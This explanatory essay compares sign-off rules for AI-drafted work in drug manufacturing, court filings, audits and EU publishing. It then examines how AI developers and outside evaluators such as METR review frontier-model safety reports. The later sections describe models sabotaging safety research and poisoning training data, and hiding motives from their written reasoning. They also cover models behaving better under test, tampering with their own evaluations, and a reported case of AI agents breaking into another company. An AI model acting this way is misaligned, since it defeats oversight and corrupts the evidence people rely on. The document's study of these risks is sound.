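US drug manufacturing rules, known as current good manufacturing practice, require every manufacturer to have a quality control unit, or quality unit. Under section 211.22, this unit can approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. It must also approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) explains that, under section 211.100, the departments concerned draft, review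 and approve each production procedure, and the quality unit then reviews and approves it too. The quality unit is therefore both reviewer and approver, but it is normally separate from the department that wants to use the procedure.

Section 211.186 more specifically requires one person to prepare, date and sign each master production record, and a second person to independently check, date and sign it. If an AI system writes the draft, the employee who instructed it can sign as the preparer, but she can't also sign as the independent checker, however carefully she has read the draft.

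Since 2008, section 211.68 has let automated equipment do some factory jobs, such as weighing ingredients, that would otherwise require one person to do the work and another to check it. One person must still confirm that the equipment worked properly. Preparing a master production record is not one of the jobs covered.

FDA's 2006 guidance on quality systems expects the quality unit to be independent of production, but accepts that in very limited circumstances one person at a very small firm may do both jobs. In that case, it recommends that another qualified person who is not involved in production review the quality work periodically.

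### AI-drafted procedures at Purolea

On 2 April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to a company in Livonia, Michigan, that made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company told inspectors in October 2025 that it had used AI agents to create its specifications, procedures and master production records to comply with FDA requirements.

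FDA objected that the company had not reviewed the AI-drafted documents to make sure they were accurate and met the rules. It called this a violation of section 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures. FDA did not object to the use of AI for drafting, and it did not cite the two-signature rule, although the AI agents had also drafted master production records.

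The inspectors also found that the company had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug that meets its specification. The company replied that it had not known about this requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it.

Proofreading the agent's documents would probably not have revealed that omission. The company relied on the agent both to write the documents and to identify which requirements applied, so it had no separate list to compare them with. The hospital report's analyst was in a similar position when she checked the draft against her outdated price list. A reviewer who compared the documents with the regulations could have found the gap, because section 211.100 is public and short.

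The company has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for work that the manufacturing rules cover, an authorised human in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This covers advice as well as documents, so it would apply to an agent's advice that validation was unnecessary. If the agent omits a requirement, however, there is no recommendation to review, so the person in the quality unit has to know the rules independently. FDA separately advised the company to hire a qualified consultant before it resumes production.

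In a warning letter, FDA tells one company how the agency reads the existing rules and threatens further action, such as seizing the company's products. The letter is not a court ruling or a new regulation, but other manufacturers can still expect inspectors to read section 211.22 the same way when they find AI-drafted procedures.

### Whether the case is about AI at all

Nichols (2026), in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, argues that Purolea had no working quality unit and tried to fill the gap with AI, so a better AI system would have made no difference. He thinks people who treat the letter as a story about AI have misread it. The inspectors found insects and filth in the factory. The company had not tested its finished drugs for microbes or properly checked its ingredients, and its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before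 release.

He is largely right. FDA did not identify any wrong sentences in an AI-written document, so the letter is not evidence of how accurate such documents are. It is also impossible to tell whether the company would have done better without AI. It might have hired a consultant who mentioned process validation, or it might have had no procedures at all.

The case does show one way AI drafting can mislead a company about its own compliance. Writing a full set of procedures used to require someone who knew the work, so a firm without such a person would usually have had little to show. An AI system can write the whole set in an afternoon. The owner of a small firm may then believe that the firm complies, and so may a customer who asks to see its procedures.

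Nichols works for Greenlight Guru, which sells quality-management software to medical device makers, so his advice to put a proper quality system in place first also suits his employer. But he sets a useful test for any firm, which is whether it can show, with more than a policy, that a qualified person reviewed any AI-assisted text before it went into an approved document.

BioPharm International describes an acceptable process for AI drafts. Its stages are much the same as those for the hospital report, though the firm doesn't have to keep every prompt. The expert who reviews the draft also compares it with how the factory works, because an AI system can write a fluent cleaning procedure for equipment the site doesn't have. The firm collects the approved source documents before drafting starts. This step matters most for a company in Purolea's position, because it prevents the drafting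 system from also deciding what the rules are.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

A signature has a different meaning in American federal courts. When a party has a lawyer, at least one lawyer must sign each paper the party files. Whoever wrote the paper, the lawyer who signs it certifies under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, or Rule 9011 in bankruptcy cases, that he has made a reasonable inquiry and that, to the best of his knowledge, the paper meets certain conditions. He must not be filing it for an improper purpose such as delay. Its legal arguments must rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing the law. Its factual claims must have evidence behind them, or be likely to have it after further investigation.

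A lawyer who inquires carefully can make a mistake without breaking the rule, but one who never opened the cited cases has little defence. US bankruptcy judge J. Barrett Marum (2025) dealt with a lawyer who had used AI to prepare a motion and checked none of its citations. Most were incorrect, and one case did not exist. Marum wrote that using AI was not in itself a problem. The lawyer was at fault for filing the motion unchecked, because by filing it she certified that existing law supported her client's position when the law she cited did not.

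Courts have since spelled out this duty for AI. LexBlog's *NY New Rules Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2026) describes a rule for New York's state courts, in force since 1 June 2026, that lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to verify independently that a filing contains no invented cases or other false information. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes a similar local rule in Manhattan's federal bankruptcy court, which requires lawyers to review and verify computer-generated content but not to disclose it. The bankruptcy court for western Oklahoma goes further and requires an attestation form, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI*.

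"Independently" has a narrower meaning in the rules for court filings than in the drug rules. The drug rules require a second person to check a master production record independently. A lawyer verifies independently if she looks up the cases herself instead of trusting the AI system, even if she also typed the request, edited the draft and signed the result. The court rules therefore allow self-review as long as it uses outside evidence.

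A signature also has consequences for lawyers who did little of the drafting. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. One was the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. The local counsel may have avoided a fine because he received the brief late, but he still had a duty to check it.

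Withdrawing a bad filing doesn't necessarily prevent sanctions. In *In re Marla C. Martin* (2025, reproduced on FindLaw), a bankruptcy judge ordered a law firm and one of its lawyers to explain fake quotations and non-existent authority in a brief. The firm withdrew the brief, but the judge still found a violation of Rule 9011 and imposed sanctions.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

Sullivan & Cromwell is one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States. It advises OpenAI on the safe use of AI, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don't Sanction Us For All These* (2026). On 9 April 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in the Manhattan bankruptcy court on behalf of liquidators whom a British Virgin Islands court had put in charge of companies in the Prince Group, a conglomerate. US prosecutors have charged the group's chairman with fraud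 and money laundering.

Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found errors in the motion's citations. They told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). Andrew Dietderich, the partner who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, learned of the errors on the evening of Thursday 16 April. He called Boies Schiller Flexner the next day to thank the firm and apologise, and wrote to the judge on Saturday.

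In Sullivan & Cromwell's letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), Dietderich admits to AI "hallucinations" and describes the precautions that should have prevented them. Lawyers at the firm must complete two training modules before using AI tools, and the firm tracks who has done so. In training, they learn to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual requires them to check every citation independently. The firm also has general policies for reviewing legal citations, whether or not anyone used AI. Dietderich wrote that the lawyers had not followed the AI policies and that the review process had missed both the invented citations and other errors, which seemed to be at least partly human.

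Some news reports describe this process as a second review, and Above the Law takes it to mean the traditional routine where a junior lawyer checks all the cases and a more senior one checks them again. Dietderich did not say how many people reviewed the motion, whether they had helped to write it, or whether they opened the cases, so the letter is not evidence that a careful, independent second reader missed the errors.

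The number of errors suggests that nobody read the motion carefully. An attached schedule lists roughly 40 corrections to six documents, about half of them to the motion itself. If a review had caught 90% of the citation errors and still left 20 in the motion, the draft would have contained about 200, which is very unlikely for a motion of some sixty paragraphs. Either the review caught a much smaller share of the errors or much of the motion was never reviewed.

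The errors were also not hard to find for people looking for them. Between Thursday evening and Saturday afternoon, the firm re-read all its filings in the case and produced the schedule. Those reviewers had the advantage of already knowing that something was wrong, but they needed at most two days for a job the firm had failed to do before filing. Because it was an emergency motion, haste may have cut the first review short, though Dietderich did not offer this as an excuse.

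Above the Law blames a subtler tendency to edit AI-written text slightly less strictly, also called automation bias. That may have played a part, but this case is poor evidence for it, because the same review also missed mistakes that the firm attributes to people. Only the firm has said which errors came from AI, and it didn't explain in its letter how it told them apart.

Nearly all of the firm's precautions were stated controls. It could prove that its lawyers had finished their training, but the letter mentions no record of who had looked up which cited case. The firm could easily have kept one by having someone other than the drafter look up each citation and initial it on a list. The staff who file papers with the court could then have refused any motion with initials missing.

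Chief Judge Martin Glenn granted the corrected motion on 23 April in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*. He does not mention the AI errors or any penalty in the opinion, though he may have raised them at the hearing the day before. The firm was still the liquidators' counsel in a later opinion. Glenn relied partly on *In re Soundview Elite*, one of the cases whose citations the firm had corrected. Judges base their own reasoning on the cases that lawyers cite, so a wrong citation can waste the court's time even when the case is real.

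Dietderich took responsibility for the failure in his letter, and Legal Cheek notes that the firm did not name the lawyers who had prepared the motion. It was therefore clear within two days who answered for the work, as an approver's accountability is supposed to ensure, but that accountability had not led anyone to check the citations beforehand. Above the Law reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued over a thousand cases of AI hallucinations in court. That count can't be used to work out how often AI-assisted filings are wrong, because nobody knows how many there have been.

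### The engagement quality reviewer

Auditors examine a company's accounts and publish an opinion that investors and lenders rely on. The engagement partner leads the audit team and is responsible for the opinion. For companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) also requires an engagement quality reviewer, who examines the team's most important judgements before the firm may release the opinion.

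The reviewer can't be a member of the audit team. Under the PCAOB's standard AS 1220, the reviewer may be a partner in the same firm or someone from outside it, but may not make decisions for the team or take over any of its duties. A partner who led either of the previous two audits of the same company can't be the reviewer, except at some small firms. As with the old device rule, the reason is that someone who approved the company's accounting last year has a stake in finding it sound this year. The international standard, ISQM 2, also bars team members and requires a two-year gap before a former lead partner can become the reviewer.

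She also has more power than reviewers in most offices. The firm can't let its client use the audit opinion until she approves, and she may not approve if she knows of a significant deficiency in the audit. The engagement partner is still responsible for the work, so an audit opinion needs the agreement of two senior people, one of whom had no part in producing it.

This rule gives less protection against errors in AI drafts than it seems to. Suppose an audit team has an AI system summarise 400 lease contracts, and one summary gives the wrong end date. The quality reviewer discusses with the partner how the team assessed the risks in the company's leases and reads the documents that support the team's conclusions, but she doesn't open 400 contracts. A team member has to catch the wrong date earlier by comparing the summaries with the contracts. These reviews often fall short even on the matters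 they are meant to cover, and PCAOB staff published a report in 2023 on the deficiencies that inspectors had found in them.

PCAOB standards require audit files to show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when, in enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the work. If a team member uses an AI system, the file must therefore still name a person for that work and show what that person did.

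In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on how auditors might use and document AI tools. The guidance included a worked example and added no new requirements. At the same time, the FRC reviewed how the largest audit firms approve such tools and found that the firms generally did not measure how the tools affected audit quality. Without such measurements, a firm does not know whether its staff catch an AI tool's mistakes. In the United States, PCAOB amendments on technology-assisted analysis apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. They cover how auditors use software to analyse data, for example to pick out unusual transactions, but not how auditors check text written by AI.

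Audit firms also sell advice, which the engagement quality rules do not cover. City AM's *Elite law firm apologises for AI ‘hallucinations’ in bankruptcy case* reports that Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report with errors caused by AI. The report was consulting work, so audit standards did not require a reviewer from outside the team.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

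The European Union's AI Act uses human review for another purpose, which is to decide whether readers must learn that a text came from an AI system. Article 50 applies to organisations that publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that it is artificial unless they meet two conditions. The text must have undergone "a process of human review or editorial control", and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. (A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.)

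Gibson (2026) reports in *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It can apply to banks, retailers and consultancies as well as newspapers, and to organisations outside the EU. Gibson describes the exemption as requiring "substantive" review and "ultimate" responsibility, but neither word is in that part of Article 50. The duty would not cover the hospital report as long as it stayed with the client. If the hospital group published the report to explain its spending to the public, it would probably need to label the report or have it reviewed.

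The exemption requires very little. The Act's text does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who prompted the system, to know the subject or to check sources. The responsible party can be a company, so no individual has to put their name to the text. A press officer could generate an article about a new tax, read it once and publish it under her employer's name without a label. A regulator might decide that one quick reading was not a review, but the wording is unclear on this point.

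Readers therefore get either a label or a reviewed text, on the assumption that review makes the label unnecessary. This assumption calls for caution, because the exemption depends on whether a review took place, not on what it found, and the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages missed most of the errors.

A publisher that relies on the exemption should keep its own record of who reviewed which version and when, in case somebody asks why the article carries no label. According to Gibson, Anthropic now adds an invisible watermark to text from supported Claude models, and the watermark survives copying and editing. It shows that Claude was involved at some point, but it doesn't show whether a person has since heavily rewritten the draft, so it can't replace that record.

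### Who may sign

The four sets of rules give different answers to whether the person who produced a draft may also release it:

| Work | Who signs or approves | Must someone independent of the drafter check it? |
|---|---|---|
| US drug procedures and specifications | The quality unit | Normally yes, because the unit is separate from production |
| US master production records | The preparer and a second person | Yes, the second person must check independently |
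| US federal court filings | A lawyer for the party | No, the drafter may check and sign |
| Audits of companies listed in the US | The engagement partner, with the quality reviewer's approval | Yes, the reviewer must come from outside the team |
| Public-interest text in the EU, without a label | No signature, but someone holds editorial responsibility | No, any human review or editorial control may do |

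An AI system can't fill any of the roles in the middle column. The FDA asks for an authorised human, courts for a lawyer, audit regulators for a qualified accountant, and the EU for a person or organisation that the law can hold responsible.

The difference over independence makes some sense given who else will check the work. Patients can't test a tablet, and investors can't inspect a company's contracts, so the rules for drugs and audits require an independent check before release. An opponent usually checks a court filing and gains from every mistake found, and then a judge reads it. That opponent is more independent than any colleague, and in the Prince Group case the opponent found mistakes that the firm's own review had missed.

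But he sees the work only after its release, and may not see it in time. The Sullivan & Cromwell motion asked for some orders *ex parte*, without the other side being heard first. A judge who grants such a request at once has only the applicant's word for what the cited cases say. Most AI-drafted reports are closer to that situation than to an ordinary lawsuit. The hospital group has hired no rival consultant to challenge its electricity report, so if the consulting firm wants an independent reader, it has to supply one before the partner signs.

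## How AI developers check their own safety reports

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also write the reports on how dangerous those systems are. A system card describes how a company tested a new model and what the tests showed. A risk report makes a broader argument about whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and whether its precautions are good enough. Governments and customers rely on both but can check little of either, because most of the evidence stays inside the company. Nobody has the job of arguing against the company's conclusions, as an opposing lawyer would in court.

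### Who drafts, reviews and decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company's own specialists assess the risks and draft a risk report every three to six months. Colleagues check the draft for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve the report and decide what the company may develop and release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

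The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparison with other companies, arguing that its own models add relatively little to an existing danger. Any company in a race could make that argument, so it makes sense to require a second approval in this case.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has several jobs that an auditor would want to separate. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives complaints from staff who think the company has broken it. Anthropic partly compensates by letting staff complain to someone else, including a director if the complaint is about the officer. It also shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees.

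Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and if Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic gave it both powers in April (Anthropic, 2026).

These reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The executives have normally approved it by then, so in the hospital report's seven stages, the expert review would come after sign-off. The reviewers' criticism can embarrass the company but probably can't change the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

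At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, acts as reviewer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI says the group may recommend a release or ask for more tests or stronger protections. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (2024) that the board's committee can delay a launch.

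When OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company, it also accepted a restriction on what its directors may consider. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), they must base safety decisions only on the company's mission, not on shareholders' financial interests. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they do. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written news summary from the OECD. That may affect the quality of the safety evidence, but it doesn't change who approves a release.

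Google DeepMind likewise keeps the decision inside the company. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council were to approve the response to a dangerous capability. A year later, however, Google took part in an outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

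### METR's review of a sabotage report

The best-documented outside review so far is that of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed the risk that the company's own models would commit sabotage, for example by weakening safety research, hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It concluded that the risk of such acts contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Four named employees wrote the report. Two others, from a team that tests the company's safety arguments, reviewed it, as did METR, the outside reviewer. The roles were clearly separate, but this was a trial run, because the models were already in use and no release depended on the outcome.

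According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, the internal review, and sample data from its tests. Anthropic also shared the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when drafting began, was below a danger threshold. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability.

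METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer models, so it had to take them on trust. To test the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

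The most valuable correction concerned the model's written reasoning. Many models write out their thoughts before they answer, and Anthropic had treated this text as evidence of whether the model had hidden motives. But if a company penalises suspicious thoughts during training, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

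Only Anthropic's staff could have found that evidence, but they went looking for it because an outsider asked.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 and 3, some of them new, because Anthropic had changed the report in the meantime. The three significant issues that remained were:

- Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it, so clean reasoning proves less than Anthropic claimed.
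- The model might recognise when it was in a test and behave better there.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data.

METR also questioned the result of an exercise resembling a planted-error test, in which auditors found a hidden flaw that researchers had trained into a model. METR said the flaw was so broad and easy to trigger that finding it was little evidence of whether Anthropic would catch a subtle one.

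METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage. That reason will weaken as models improve. Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential information before publication, and it made no changes.

Later reviews have lagged behind the models. Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) published its review about a month later, in two versions because Anthropic had revised the report in between. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned the survey evidence in Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. By then Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview, a model that neither the argument nor the review covered.

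### Models that help to assess themselves

People assessed the models in these reports, but models increasingly do part of that work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. Self-preference, in which a model gives too much credit to work by models in its own family, could inflate such a figure.

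A constant bias could not explain the whole rise, since it would have inflated February's figure too. But if a newer model rated the later months, the bias may have changed. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's scores.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that staff who were short of time had used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could tamper with its tests in this way, but thought the danger was small because other evaluations had revealed no hidden goals. This is a good answer if people ran those other evaluations without the model's help. Otherwise, the same risk applies to them. Complete separation is difficult because Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

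Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that once models can automate research, they may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends that all AI companies then investigate thoroughly whether AI systems have corrupted key evidence, but it does not promise to do this itself if other companies don't.

The policy also includes a plan to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. People reading the results will need to know how much the search misses. In 2025, METR advised testing such monitors on models trained to misbehave and on incidents already identified by people. These tests would give Anthropic a miss rate that doesn't depend on a model's assessment of itself.

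### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason. Outside testers have often received only the finished model shortly before release, but a model can do harm inside the company long before then. Apollo, which tests models for covert disobedience, argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

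The evaluators and the companies disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. But two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports.

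Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an agreement with METR. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

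Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after this review. An evaluator that hopes for broader rights has some reason to be agreeable, even if nobody asks it to be.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should not have other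 significant business with the companies they evaluate. The PCAOB's reasoning about who may review an audit supports their concern.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

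Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The terms are still better than in June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish a test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Formosa Deportiva's reprint of a CNBC article, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two will probably say less, and one of the two says this is already happening.

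### The White House accord and Illinois

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page voluntary agreement. It sets up no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both claim an independent audit after very different examinations.

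The accord's signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Illinois is the exception to the voluntary approach and will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor who comes once a year can find broken promises but can't approve each new model before its release.

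| Arrangement | What the outsider can do | Who pays | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Investigate and publish, with narrow redactions | Probably METR | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Test models and safeguards; terms not settled when announced | Anthropic | No |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Investigate agreed questions | Unclear | No |
| White House accord | Assess whether a company's controls work | Probably each company | No |
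| Illinois audits | Audit once a year from 2028 | Probably each company | Yes |

None of the arrangements made in 2026 lets an outside evaluator block a release. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic was discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, so METR probably funds its own work. Self-funding protects an evaluator's independence but limits how many people it can send.

### Who should have the last word

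The companies have several reasons to keep the decision. They know their models best, and only Anthropic could have discovered that its first answer about training pressure was wrong. Some of the evidence could help attackers or competitors if it were shared. Anthropic argues in its scaling policy that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. Anthropic said when it announced the Accenture partnership that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", and giving an evaluator a veto might make that responsibility less clear.

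Critics reply that the companies choose their examiners and decide what those examiners may see. Some experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards and legislation, this leaves evaluators at the companies' mercy. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. An evaluator could find a serious problem and report it accurately in public, and the company could still go ahead with the release.

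Confidentiality is the weakest of the companies' reasons. It justifies limiting what evaluators publish, but an evaluator who has already seen the evidence could vote on a release without publishing any of it. Responsibility isn't decisive either, because an audit partner remains responsible for an opinion even though the quality reviewer can delay it. The companies' argument that they know more is stronger, though it weakens as evaluators gain access.

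The best argument against giving AI evaluators a veto today is that they lack the common standards, regulator and recognised qualification that make an auditor's veto workable. There is no settled standard even for what evaluators should see, and a company could shop around for a lenient one.

Requiring a company to wait for an outside review would restrict it less than giving the reviewer a veto. The company would still make the final decision, but it could not release a model until the reviewer had reported and its executives had answered each objection in writing. METR's pilot review took about ten weeks, a long time in this industry, but under its policy Anthropic already expects reviewers to finish in 30 days. Evaluators who have followed a model through its training should need even less time, since they would already know most of the evidence when they received the report.
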